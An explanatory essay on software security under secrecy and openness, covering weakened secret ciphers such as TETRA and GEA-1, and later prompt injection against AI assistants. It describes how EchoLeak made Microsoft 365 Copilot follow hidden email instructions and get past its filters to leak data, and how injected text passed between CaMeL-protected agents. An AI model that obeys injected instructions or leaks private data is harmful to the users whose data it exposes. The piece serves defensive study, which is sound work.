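People find more flaws when they look for them. OpenSSL protected a large share of the world's web traffic but had only a few regular developers when Heartbleed, a serious flaw in it, became public in 2014. Heartbleed brought the project attention and money. By the end of 2016, its developers were making three times as many changes a month, and they had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. Chromium has many paid engineers, and its flaws have the shortest average lifetime in the table.

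The firmware flaw is harder to reconcile with Raymond's claim, since several groups of people had looked at that code and missed the flaw. No flaw could count against the claim if every miss were explained by saying that too few people had looked. The number of people who examine code probably matters less than whether any of them considers the case that triggers the flaw. AI makes it much easier to consider many cases, including in neglected code.

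Google found the firmware flaw in May 2026, and Anthropic found it independently in early September. In Anderson's example, where all bugs are equally rare, two teams would seldom find the same one. The overlap here suggests that AI reviewers tend to notice the same flaws first. If so, a defender who searches early with a good model would benefit, but an attacker with a similar model could also have found this flaw in the months before it was fixed.

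Google and Anthropic could search EDK II because it was public. No outsider could have read a secret version in the same way, so these finds don't show that open code is worse than closed code. Journalists favour the oldest flaws and rarely mention searches that found nothing, so the ages of the 2026 finds are not typical.

Comparable numbers for closed code are rare. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The total doesn't show how serious or old the issues were, or how much code they came from, so nobody can use it to compare Anthropic's code with Linux. But it suggests that a company with skilled engineers and full access to its own code can still have a large backlog of flaws that outsiders would never hear about.

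### Code written by AI

Programmers used to understand at least the code they had just written. With AI, they can add working code without reading it closely, so software may start out opaque to the people responsible for it.

Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) tested the security of code written by language models. Their benchmark, *BaxBench*, has 392 tasks in which a model writes the server side of a web application. They checked whether each program worked, then attacked it. On average, they could exploit about half of the programs that worked correctly, and a customer who tested only the ordinary functions would have accepted these programs.

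In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents 200 requests for new features in real open-source projects. One agent, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, produced working code for 61% of the requests, but code that was both working and secure for only 10.5%. The researchers chose requests for which human programmers had originally written vulnerable code, so the results don't show that people would have done better. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, and current models may well write safer code.

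Less is known about how well developers understand what AI writes for them. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers complete tasks with a Python library they had not used before, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the group without it averaged 67%.

Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who left most of the work to it generally scored below 40%, while those who asked it to explain ideas or the code it had written scored 65% or more. The participants chose how to use the assistant, so the ones who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn. The quiz covered the library rather than security, and nobody checked whether the programmers with lower scores would also miss more vulnerabilities.

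## Case reports: secret components that were later opened

Outsiders can't trace the history of code that its owner withholds, but occasionally someone exposes a secret component by taking a device apart, leaking the design or getting access through a court case. People can then check how well the component was made and whether its designers weakened it on purpose.

### The MIFARE Classic card

MIFARE Classic is a contactless card that the Dutch chipmaker NXP and its predecessors sold from 1994 onward. Passengers in London and the Netherlands paid fares with it, and many offices used it to open doors. The card and the reader used Crypto-1, a cipher the company kept secret, to prove to each other that they knew a 48-bit key.

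In December 2007, Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz announced that they had dissolved the plastic of a MIFARE Classic card, photographed the chip's layers under a microscope and worked out most of the cipher from its logic gates. In 2008, a group at Radboud University in Nijmegen recovered the cipher more cheaply by studying how cards and readers reacted to carefully chosen messages.

The design had two serious flaws. The card's random numbers could take only about 65,000 values and depended on how long the card had been switched on, so an attacker with good timing could get the same number again. The cipher also calculated each bit of output from every other bit of its internal state, which let an attacker solve for the odd and even bits separately. Trying all 2⁴⁸ keys at a million a second would take nine years, but the Radboud group could recover the key from one or two exchanges with a reader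 in less than a second, and then copy a card.

These mistakes lasted about 14 years, and nothing suggests that anyone planted them. NXP asked a Dutch court to stop the Radboud group from publishing, but the court refused in July 2008.

### The GEA-1 mobile data cipher

GEA-1 encrypted emails and web pages on 2G phones from the 1990s onwards, and its design was also secret. According to Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists* (2021), an anonymous source gave the cipher and its successor, GEA-2, to the university's researchers, who first checked that both were genuine.

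The cipher GEA-1 uses a 64-bit key to fill three registers, A, B and C. *Cryptanalysis of GEA-1 and GEA-2* (Leurent, 2022) explains that the filling procedure gives A and C only 2⁴⁰ possible starting combinations, although they hold 64 bits between them and could have 2⁶⁴. An attacker can therefore make a table of the output from all 2³² starting values of B, try each of the 2⁴⁰ combinations of A and C, and look up which B fits the intercepted traffic. *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (Beierle, Derbez and colleagues, 2021) reports that this attack needs 44.5 GiB of memory and as little as 65 bits of known cipher output.

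The researchers concluded that the weakness was deliberate. Leurent describes a million experiments with similar, randomly chosen filling procedures, none of which allowed fewer than 2⁵⁵ combinations. In the 1990s, France allowed companies to export encryption with 40-bit security, which is exactly what GEA-1 provides. This evidence is circumstantial, but hard to explain any other way.

GEA-2 was hardly more secure than GEA-1, but the researchers found no sign that anyone had weakened it on purpose. Secrecy had hidden both the planted weakness in GEA-1 and the apparently accidental one in GEA-2.

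Phone makers should have removed GEA-1 by 2013, but researchers still found it in current iPhones and Android phones in 2021. By then it posed little danger, because most data travelled over newer networks with further encryption.

### TETRA police radio

ETSI, a European standards body, standardised the TETRA radio system in 1995. It published most of the standard but showed the ciphers only to manufacturers and others who signed a confidentiality agreement. Midnight Blue, a Dutch security company, says TETRA is used in more than 100 countries and is the most common police radio system outside the US. Armies, railways and power companies also rely on it.

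In *All cops are broadcasting* (2023), Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels describe extracting three of the four original ciphers from an ordinary Motorola radio. They used one flaw to take over the main processor, then exploited missing memory protection to control a second processor, which ran the ciphers in a sealed area. They couldn't read that area, but they could time its decryptions. By pushing parts of a lookup table out of fast memory, they made some decryptions slightly slower, and the pattern of delays revealed the key that protected the ciphers.

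One of the ciphers, TEA1, takes an 80-bit key but compresses it to 32 bits, which leaves about 4.3 billion possible keys. A gaming graphics card tried them all in 52 seconds. The attacker only has to listen, so the network's owner can't detect the attack.

In Zetter's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired ETSI's TETRA committee, would not call the shortened key a backdoor but agreed that the cipher could not have been exported with 80 bits of real strength. The experts who designed the cipher, some of whom worked for governments, hadn't told the TETRA group about the shorter key before delivering it. Manufacturers knew, but their customers generally did not. Murgatroyd thought that 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier, and Midnight Blue responded by running the attack on a laptop from 1998.

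Others may have known about the weakness in TEA1 for years. Hackaday's *Did TETRA have a backdoor hidden in encrypted police and military radios* (2023) cites a leaked American diplomatic cable from 2006 that described the encryption in some TETRA equipment as "less than 40-bits". Meijer and colleagues also learned that the Bochum group had obtained TEA1 from an anonymous source and found the same weakness, but didn't intend to publish the finding.

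The researchers found other flaws that look like mistakes. TETRA's ciphers produce a stream of random-looking bits, which the radio combines with the message. If a radio uses the same stream twice, someone who can guess one message can read the other. To avoid this, TETRA feeds the current network time into the cipher, but radios accept the time from broadcasts that anyone can forge. An attacker with a false base station can set a radio's clock back and make it reuse an old stream, whichever cipher it uses.

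That part of the standard was public, so anyone could have found this flaw without the secret ciphers. Meijer and colleagues suspect that the secrecy around the rest discouraged people from looking. Murgatroyd was only partly right to argue that, apart from TEA1, all the flaws were in the open protocol and had nothing to do with the secret algorithms. Two of them, in how the system hides radios' identities and how it agrees on keys, became apparent only after the researchers had the secret parts.

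ETSI recommended a second layer of encryption, from one radio to another, to protect against the TEA1 weakness. In 2025, Midnight Blue examined one such product, from the radio maker Sepura. Critical Comms' *Midnight Blue discovers more TETRA vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that one version of it cuts a 128-bit key to 56 bits. Bokslag (2025) calls this weakening intentional. Schneier (2025), in *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios*, quotes a news report that it isn't clear who uses that version or whether they know about the weakness. Midnight Blue also found that ETSI's fix for the clock problem didn't work.

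The table compares the shortened keys. The times assume 100 million guesses a second, roughly the speed the graphics card reached on TEA1. The figure for TEA4, another TETRA cipher, comes from *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*.

| Cipher | Stated key | Effective key | Time to try every stated key | Time to try every effective key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEA1 | 80 bits | 32 bits | 380 million years | 43 seconds |
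| GEA-1 | 64 bits | 40 bits | 5,800 years | 3 hours |
| TEA4 | 80 bits | 56 bits | 380 million years | 23 years |
| Sepura's weakened version | 128 bits | 56 bits | about 10²³ years | 23 years |

An attacker with 1,000 such cards could reduce 23 years to about eight days.

In November 2023, ETSI decided to publish its TETRA ciphers, including three new ones that it had meant to keep secret. ETSI (2023) explained that effective scrutiny of public ciphers lets people find and fix flaws before the ciphers are widely used.

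### Toyota's throttle software

Toyota's electronic throttle software was secret too, but its critics complained mainly that the code was tangled. The software controls how far the throttle opens when a driver presses the accelerator pedal. After many reports of cars speeding up on their own, the US road safety regulator asked NASA to investigate. NASA's engineers examined more than 280,000 lines of code and tested the hardware. In February 2011 they reported that they had found no electronic cause for the dangerous incidents, but warned that this did not prove one impossible.

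Software experts for people suing Toyota later spent many months examining the code in a guarded room. They testified in an Oklahoma case about a 2005 Camry that crashed in 2007, killing one woman and injuring another. They had counted 67 functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 50, which is rated untestable on a common scale. The function that calculated the throttle angle scored 146. It was about 1,300 lines long, and there was no plan for testing it on its own.

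Thomas McCabe proposed this score in 1976. For a simple function, it is the number of decisions plus one:

```
cyclomatic complexity = decisions + 1
```

The bank's `transfer` function has one `if`, so its cyclomatic complexity is 2. A tester needs at most that many tests to see both outcomes of every decision. McCabe suggested limiting a function's complexity to about 10.

A score of 146 means the function contains 145 decisions. If they were independent and came one after another, the function would have 2¹⁴⁵ possible routes (about 4 × 10⁴³), too many to test. But a function that picks one of 146 messages from a list can have the same score and only 146 routes, which are easy to test. Calling a function with a high score "untestable" is therefore a rule of thumb. The score suggests that testers have probably missed something, but it doesn't show that anything is wrong.

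The experts also looked for actual faults. Michael Barr testified that a single flipped bit in memory could stop one of the computer's tasks and leave the throttle open, and that the safety checks might not catch it. According to Barr, NASA had relied on Toyota's information that the main processor's memory could correct such errors, but the memory in the 2005 Camry could not. The experts could not prove that such an error had occurred in the crash. The jury found against Toyota in October 2013 and awarded $3 million.

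Two groups of specialists had read the source code and disagreed about how safe it was. By contrast, when a cipher's design became public, a few researchers could demonstrate the weakness and others could repeat the attack. Access to code resolves much less when the code is hard to follow.

### The leaked Windows 2000 source

Microsoft kept the source code of Windows 2000 secret, but much of it leaked in 2004. Twinkle (2026), an AI agent run by the security researcher Matt Suiche, audited the leaked code and listed 45 possible flaws. It matched four groups of them directly to vulnerabilities that Microsoft had patched 6, 13, 23 and 25 years after the system's release.

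The most concrete match is in a service for monitoring network equipment. A comment in the code records that on 2 March 1998 a developer removed a limit on the length of incoming data. Microsoft patched a flaw there in December 2006. Before the patch, according to the audit, an attacker could have corrupted the service's memory with one network message, without logging in.

The other matches are less certain. Twinkle's summary states that all four came from findings with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10, but the detailed text gives three of them a 6. The audit's author also had the list of published vulnerabilities and was looking for code that fitted them, which is much easier than finding unknown flaws and makes coincidental matches more likely.

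Another problem with the 25-year match, in the Windows file system, is that the audit takes details of the flaw from PT SWARM's *Buried in the Log. Exploiting a 20 years old NTFS Vulnerability* (2025), which is about a different vulnerability in another function. The audit dates the article to March 2025 and credits four people, while a record at GCVE (2025) shows that the company announced it in July and credited Sergey Tarasov. The public description of the flaw that Microsoft patched in March, reproduced in Rapid7's *Microsoft Windows* (2025), doesn't name a function. The match may still be right, but these sources can't confirm it.

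Finding an unknown flaw in leaked code would be better evidence. Twinkle credits a researcher called R00tkitSMM with doing this in another leaked version of Windows, where two discoveries led to patches in 2016. Secrecy had kept outside reviewers away from that code, but Microsoft's own programmers could always read it, so secrecy can't explain why they missed the flaws.

### The secret components nobody hears about

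The published cases probably make secret components look worse than they are on the whole. Researchers tend to choose targets they already suspect, and a researcher who spends a year opening a secret cipher and finds it sound may have nothing to present at a conference. Measuring the share of secret components that are flawed would require picking them at random, opening them all and publishing every result.

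Meijer and colleagues reported on every TETRA cipher they extracted, not only the weak ones. They found no serious weakness in TEA2, the cipher for European emergency services. TEA3 has an odd lookup table in which two inputs give the same output, but Gregor Leander, a cryptographer at Bochum, told Zetter that his team couldn't see a way to exploit it. So two of the three secret ciphers held up, at least in these first examinations.

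Public designs also fail, so accidental flaws in secret ones don't by themselves show that secrecy made things worse. The case against secrecy is stronger when a design was deliberately weakened. Meijer and colleagues say that anyone who knew the TEA1 algorithm would notice the shortened key. If ETSI had published the algorithm in 1995, customers would soon have known that their 80-bit cipher had 32 bits of strength. A deliberate weakness might be hidden even in a published design, but because TEA1 was secret, its designers didn't need to disguise theirs.

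### Secrecy as a way to buy time

The strongest argument for secrecy is that it delays attackers while defenders find and fix flaws. This is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle if the system would stay secure even if the secret got out. In Anderson's model, a vendor gains this advantage if it tests with the source code while attackers have to work without it.

How long secrecy delays an attack depends on the attacker. Academic researchers published no detailed analysis of TETRA's ciphers for 28 years, yet Midnight Blue began its project in January 2021 and took its findings to the Dutch authorities that December. A government with more people, or a spy at a manufacturer, could presumably have learned the same things earlier. Murgatroyd said that nobody knew of any attacks on TETRA, but then agreed that an intelligence agency wouldn't reveal one. The delay also did little for TEA1's customers,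 because nobody used it to replace the cipher or warn them.

Short-term secrecy has a better record, and critics of secret design use it too. Midnight Blue held back its findings for more than a year and a half so manufacturers could prepare updates. During that time, people knew about the flaws and were working on them.

AI has made this kind of delay more valuable, because attackers can study a published fix to learn what it repairs. In *Security and Vendor response*, Saini describes companies that collect AI-discovered flaws privately and give the fixes to paying subscribers or approved members before telling the public. These companies argue that an attacker can turn a published fix into a working attack within hours. Saini worries that the security of open-source software will come to depend on who pays for early access.

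### Should projects close their source?

In April 2026, Cal.com, a company that makes scheduling software, announced that after five years of publishing its main code, it would stop because AI had made this too risky for customers' data (Pumfleet, 2026, *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*). A separate version for hobbyists would stay open. Pumfleet, the chief executive, wrote that "Open source is dead" the next day, according to FOSS Force.

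Sameer Al-Sakran of Metabase, which makes open-source data analysis software, shared the concern about AI. In *Welcome to the strip mining era of open source security* (2026), he predicted that mass scanning with language models would uncover many security flaws in anything with public source code.

Sam Saffron, a co-founder of the forum software company Discourse, announced that its code would stay open. He accepted that the threat from AI is real and that closing the source can buy time, but argued that AI systems don't need source code, since they can also analyse compiled programs and probe online services from outside (Discourse, 2026). Over the previous few months, Discourse's own team had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic on its public code, and found and fixed a very large number of hidden security issues.

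In *Closed source also has similar problems* (2026), a comment on the Linux news site LWN, a reader using the name nim-nim objected that attacking compiled programs takes more than pointing an AI agent at a disassembler, a tool that turns a compiled program back into readable instructions. The commenter also noted that announcing an attack on open software carries less legal risk than announcing one on a product whose owner has expensive lawyers. If so, public reports will exaggerate AI's success against open code relative to closed code.

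The central question in the dispute is how much longer AI takes to find a flaw without the source, which is λ in Anderson's model. If AI reads compiled programs almost as well as source code, closing the source does very little to protect a program that customers install. Cal.com has a better case for its hosted service, because it runs the main program on its own servers. Attackers don't get even a compiled copy and can only send requests and study the replies.

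People keep the copies they downloaded before the source was closed, so an AI can still search them for old flaws that remain in the product. It's FOSS reports that Cal.com had already rewritten important parts of its private version, including the code that handles logins and data. That makes the old copies less useful to attackers, but it also means that volunteers who reviewed the public code had not been checking the system customers used.

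It's FOSS also criticises Cal.com for treating AI only as an attacker's tool. Discourse uses AI to search its open code for flaws, and a company that closes its source can do the same.

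## Systems built around a language model: securing what surrounds an opaque part

Cal.com's programmers can still read the code they withdrew from the public, but a company that builds a product on a language model can't read the model in the same way, even if it owns the weights. The company does write the ordinary software around the model, which controls what text goes in and what the output can cause. If that software is strict enough, the whole system might be secure even though nobody understands the model.

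### An email assistant as a diagram

Suppose an assistant can search a user's mailbox, summarise messages, send replies and delete mail. A data flow diagram of it would have these arrows:

```
outside senders    → mailbox             messages
user               → assistant program   "Summarise today's email"
mailbox            → assistant program   today's messages
assistant program  → language model      request and messages, as one text
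language model     → assistant program   a summary, or a tool call
assistant program  → send tool           recipient and text
assistant program  → delete tool         which message to delete
assistant program  → user                summary
```

The model can't send or delete anything by itself. It can only write a tool call, which is a line in an agreed format that the assistant program recognises and carries out.

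Most of this diagram is as useful as the web shop's. The user's request is trusted, and the mailbox's messages are untrusted because anyone can write to it. The diagram stops helping where the assistant program joins the two into one text for the model. A reviewer can't draw a trust boundary inside the model between the request and the messages, because any word of the output may depend on any word of the input. If the model then writes a tool call, the program can't determine whether it came from the user's request or from a sentence in a stranger's email.

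An attacker exploits this by putting instructions in text that the model will process, a technique called prompt injection. A message might tell the assistant to forward the user's private mail. The injection is indirect if the attacker has no access to the assistant and relies on it to pick up the text from an email, document or web page. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found real phishing emails designed to manipulate both the human reader and an AI assistant.

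### Why the fix for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, which programmers know how to prevent with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder and supplies the text from a form separately, instead of pasting it into the command. What the command does is already fixed, so the database treats the text as data.

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models don't inherently separate instructions from data. A model repeatedly predicts the next token from all the tokens before it, and nothing in that process distinguishes the two. Developers can mark untrusted text, train the model to prioritise the user's instructions, or scan for suspicious phrases. These measures make attacks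 less likely to work, but they add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully removed, and that a model may be the wrong choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

This argument is about how current models work, and it doesn't rule out a future model that keeps the two apart. Recent evidence supports the argument for now. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition that produced universal attacks, which succeeded on 21 of 41 target behaviours and against several families of models.

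Better training and filters could make successful attacks rare, but that may not be enough. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that a 99% detection rate is a failure in security, because attackers will look for the other 1%. If every new wording had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 300 would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

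David C suggests thinking of the model as a "confusable deputy". In older software, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix this flaw in ordinary software, but David C argues that they can't fix it in a language model, so they should limit the damage the model can do. One simple rule is that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. A stranger can't delete a user's mail, so a model reading the stranger's message shouldn't be able to either.

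### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way to make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak confidential data. Copilot is an assistant that can search an employee's email and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that the attacker only had to send the employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal documents and follow the instructions hidden in it. Its answer then caused the employee's software to send private information to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything.

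Several safeguards around the model failed. A classifier meant to detect injected instructions missed the email, and a filter meant to remove outside links from Copilot's answers left one in. Another safeguard limited which web addresses the answer could contact, but an approved Microsoft service provided a way around it.

Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public announcement in June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers, so EchoLeak shows only that such an attack was possible in a widely used product.

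The model's response to the hidden instructions was only part of the problem. The surrounding system also put a stranger's email and confidential files into the same input, then let the answer start a network connection. A data flow diagram could have shown that connection as an arrow from the displayed answer to the internet. Microsoft could have removed the connection without understanding the model's weights, though it would have lost some features. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside content separate from internal documents, but accept that Copilot might then ignore relevant information.

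Customers can't always see the path by which data leaks. Researchers found a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that affected users who had connected it to Gmail. The private data left from the provider's servers, so monitoring software on the customer's own computers and network could have missed the leak. The provider fixed the flaw in August 2025.

### Six ways to limit what the model can cause

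In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) assume that attackers will sometimes succeed in manipulating the model. They argue that once an agent (a model that uses tools to carry out tasks) has taken in untrusted text, the system must make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on today's models can guarantee this, so each of their six designs restricts what the agent can do.

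| Design | How it works | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results | Nothing, if it is in the results; text in the user's request can still affect the choice |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any outside data | Change the contents of an email that the plan sends |
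| Map-reduce | A separate run of the model examines each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Change the answer about its own document |
| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools; another, with no tools, processes untrusted text | Change what the second model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and tool-less models | Change values that the program handles |
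| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Affect the steps before the deletion |

Suppose a user asks the email assistant to send today's schedule to a manager. Under plan-then-execute, the model commits to two steps, reading the calendar and emailing the manager, before it receives any calendar entries. An entry with a hidden instruction can't add a third step or change the manager's address, but it can make the assistant send the manager a false schedule.

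Map-reduce suits a request to find this month's invoices and send them to the accounts department. If one model reads all the files together, a malicious file can contain instructions to send other documents too. With map-reduce, a separate run of the model judges each file and can answer only yes or no, and ordinary code then collects the files marked "yes". A malicious file can then at most cause itself to be counted as an invoice.

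Context minimisation defends against attacks in the user's own request. A car dealer's chatbot might turn a customer's message into a database search for current offers, then delete the message before writing a reply. If the message also contained an instruction to offer a huge discount, that instruction would be gone by the time the model quoted a price.

Another option is to ask the user to approve every email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think this would stop many attacks if users paid close attention, but even a careful user could miss private information hidden in an ordinary-looking reply. Checking is also harder on a smartwatch or by voice than on a desktop screen.

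### CaMeL, step by step

The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It combines the dual-model and code-then-execute designs and adds checks on where each piece of data came from. Willison, who proposed the dual-model design in 2023, explains CaMeL using the example of a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about a meeting.

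A "privileged" model receives the request, but not the email, and writes a short program like this:

```
message = read_latest_email()
address = quarantined_model("find Bob's address", message)
send_email(to = address, text = "Our meeting is tomorrow.")
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time. On the first line, it fetches the email and attaches labels to it. These labels, called capabilities, record where a value came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). On the second line, the interpreter passes the email to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools and can only return an address. Because the address came from the email, the interpreter labels it as untrusted too.

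Before the third line sends anything, the interpreter checks a policy. The policy might allow email to addresses the user already trusts and require the interpreter to ask the user about any other. The policy is also ordinary code, so nobody has to trust a model to apply it.

Suppose the email contains hidden text that makes the quarantined model return an attacker's address. The privileged model never receives that text, so the program stays the same. With the dual-model design alone, the reminder would go to the attacker, as would a document if the user had asked to send Bob one. CaMeL's interpreter would detect that the address came from an untrusted email and wasn't on the trusted list, and would pause for the user's approval. The policy would not catch a wrong address that belonged to another trusted contact.

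People also have to write these policies and keep them up to date. Willison worries about this, and about users who get so many approval requests that they start approving all of them.

CaMeL's policies check only the tool call the program is about to make. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before anything runs. One example rule forbids an automated security assistant from cutting a computer off from the network without the incident response team's approval. Their system converts the privileged model's program into a map of its possible steps, and a standard verification tool searches for any path that breaks the rule. If it finds one, the privileged model receives that path as feedback and tries to repair its program. The check treats loops cautiously, so it may reject some safe programs. This is formal verification of the short program the model wrote, not of the model itself.

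### How much usefulness CaMeL gives up

AgentDojo, the usual test for these defences, has 97 simulated tasks, such as paying bills and handling email, and 629 attack cases. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

Later tests found a much larger drop in task completion. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reran CaMeL's published code on all of AgentDojo through an adapter. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which presents a competing design called Randori, ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with policy checks switched on. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder set of 60 tasks covering shopping, software projects and everyday errands. The table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack.

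| Test | CaMeL | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, as reported in *Prompt Injection 2.0* | 77% | 84% with no defence |
| AgentDojo, rerun in *SecureClaw* | 30% | 61% with SecureClaw |
| AgentDojo banking tasks, in *The LLMbda Calculus* | 37.5% | about twice as many with Randori |
| AgentDyn | 0% | 53% with no defence (GPT-4o) |

None of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL in SecureClaw's rerun. The usefulness figures are harder to compare because both AgentDojo reruns came from people with a rival system to promote, and an adapter can itself cause failures. With its policy checks off, CaMeL did about as well as Randori on the banking tasks, which suggests that the policies were too strict. For example, a payment to an account number taken from a bill depends on untrusted data, so a strict policy might block it even if the user had asked to pay that bill.

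AgentDyn's result has a different cause. Li and colleagues found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way, which makes the set easier for a system that plans everything at the start. They designed every task in AgentDyn to require replanning and included helpful instructions from outside, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. CaMeL can't adapt its program to an instruction that appears partway through a task, and it completed no tasks with any of the four models tested. Real workloads probably fall between the two sets, but they are moving towards AgentDyn as companies give agents broader tasks.

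Looser defences let an agent complete more tasks but also let more attacks through. When the user's request was repeated after every tool result, GPT-4o completed 63% of AgentDyn's tasks, but 31% of attacks succeeded. Li and colleagues saw more promise in a model that Meta had trained to resist injections, which completed 55% of the tasks and let through 9% of attacks. The tests used a standard attack that newer models have probably encountered in training, so a determined attacker might succeed more often than these figures suggest.

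*Kairos* (2026), a more recent system, narrows the gap. It enforces security where the agent's actions reach the outside world and can hold some of those actions back. On AgentDyn, it let through 1.7% of attacks, compared with 37.8% for the undefended agent. Without an attack, the agent completed 51.7% of tasks with the defence and 53.3% without it. During attacks, it completed 37.1% of the users' tasks with the defence and 55.5% without it. An attacker who can't steal anything may therefore still be able to stop the agent from completing its tasks.

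### When the boundary moves

A design that is safe for one agent can fail when several work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave three agents CaMeL's protection, with no extra policies. One agent, the coordinator, received a request to send a colleague named Julie a summary of job applicants' details. It asked a database agent for the details, then asked a notification agent to send the summary.

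An instruction hidden in the database told the system to also email the details to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator both correctly treated this text as untrusted data. But the coordinator included the summary, which contained the instruction, in its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it trusted the hidden instruction and added a step that sent the details outside.

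Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by connecting the agents through two channels, one for trusted instructions and one for data. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% of the time when each agent used CaMeL separately, and never with the two channels. The 0.2% rate shows that the benchmark's attacks seldom exploited this gap, although an attacker who knew about it could. The separate channels made the agents less useful, but only slightly for the strongest models.

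Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen pose another problem, because each click normally depends on what the screen shows. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan in advance, with a branch for each situation it could predict. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five tool calls and four branches in AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance that leading models achieve without this restriction.

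Attackers couldn't add steps to such a plan, but they could influence which branch the agent took. In one test, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan already told the agent to close cookie notices, so it clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. CaMeL's usual policies are little help here. A policy can distinguish sending money from reading a calendar, but a click can do almost anything.

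### Safe permissions and poor judgement

None of these designs makes the model's answers more reliable. If a user asks which of today's emails are urgent, a hidden instruction can make the quarantined model leave out a fraud warning from the bank. The assistant calls no forbidden tool and no data leaves the system, but the user misses the warning.

David C's example of a recruiting tool shows the same limit. The tool asks a language model to score each applicant's CV, and one applicant hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it. Map-reduce stops that sentence from affecting other applicants' scores, and removing the model's tools stops it from sending anything. But the employer wants the model's judgement of that CV, and restricting the model's permissions can't protect that judgement. The model could also score CVs badly without an attacker, because of something it learned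 in training.

For the same reason, a well-designed system partly protects against a planted trigger. A trigger in an email reaches only the quarantined model, and the worst result is a false value. If the trigger is in the user's own request, however, it reaches the privileged model, which writes the program. The policies would still block some harmful programs, but CaMeL otherwise relies on that model to write a program that does what the user asked.

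Limiting a language model's permissions works best where harm requires an action that software can recognise, such as sending a file or making a payment. It is much weaker where harm comes from somebody believing a wrong answer. In those cases, the owner has to test the model's answers, inspect its internals, or have a person check its work.

### Model cards, system cards and bills of materials

A company that buys a model can diagram its own software, but it depends largely on the developer's documents to understand the model. Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, briefly summarise a model's intended uses, training data, test results and known limits. System cards, such as the one for Claude Mythos Preview, are usually much longer and also cover safety tests and the safeguards around the model. An AI bill of materials lists the model's version and supplier,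 its datasets, the software libraries it needs and their licences.

If researchers discover that someone poisoned a public dataset, a company with a good bill of materials can quickly find out which of its products used that dataset. A Polish hospital that sees weak results in Polish on a model card knows to run its own tests.

But none of them can supply a design for the learned part, because nobody wrote one. The web shop's documentation can state that the checkout charges the total stored in the database, and a reviewer can compare that statement with the code. A model's developer can document its layers, training method and test scores, but nobody specified how the model should decide that an email is urgent, so a reviewer has no such statement to compare with the weights.

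A model with a planted trigger could have nearly the same model card as a clean one. The bill of materials would name the dataset without revealing any poisoned documents in it. It might include a digital fingerprint of the model file, which the customer could use to confirm that they received the file the developer released, but not that the file was safe.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act makes some documentation compulsory. Its most detailed requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include tools for screening job applicants. They would apply to the recruiting tool, but usually not to an ordinary email assistant.

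The provider of a high-risk system must prepare technical documentation before selling it and keep the documentation up to date. The documentation must describe the system's purpose, its general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and how its software components fit together. It must also cover the training data and its origin, human oversight, the tests and their results, cybersecurity measures and risk management. Authorities can ask to see the documentation, but the provider doesn't have to publish it.

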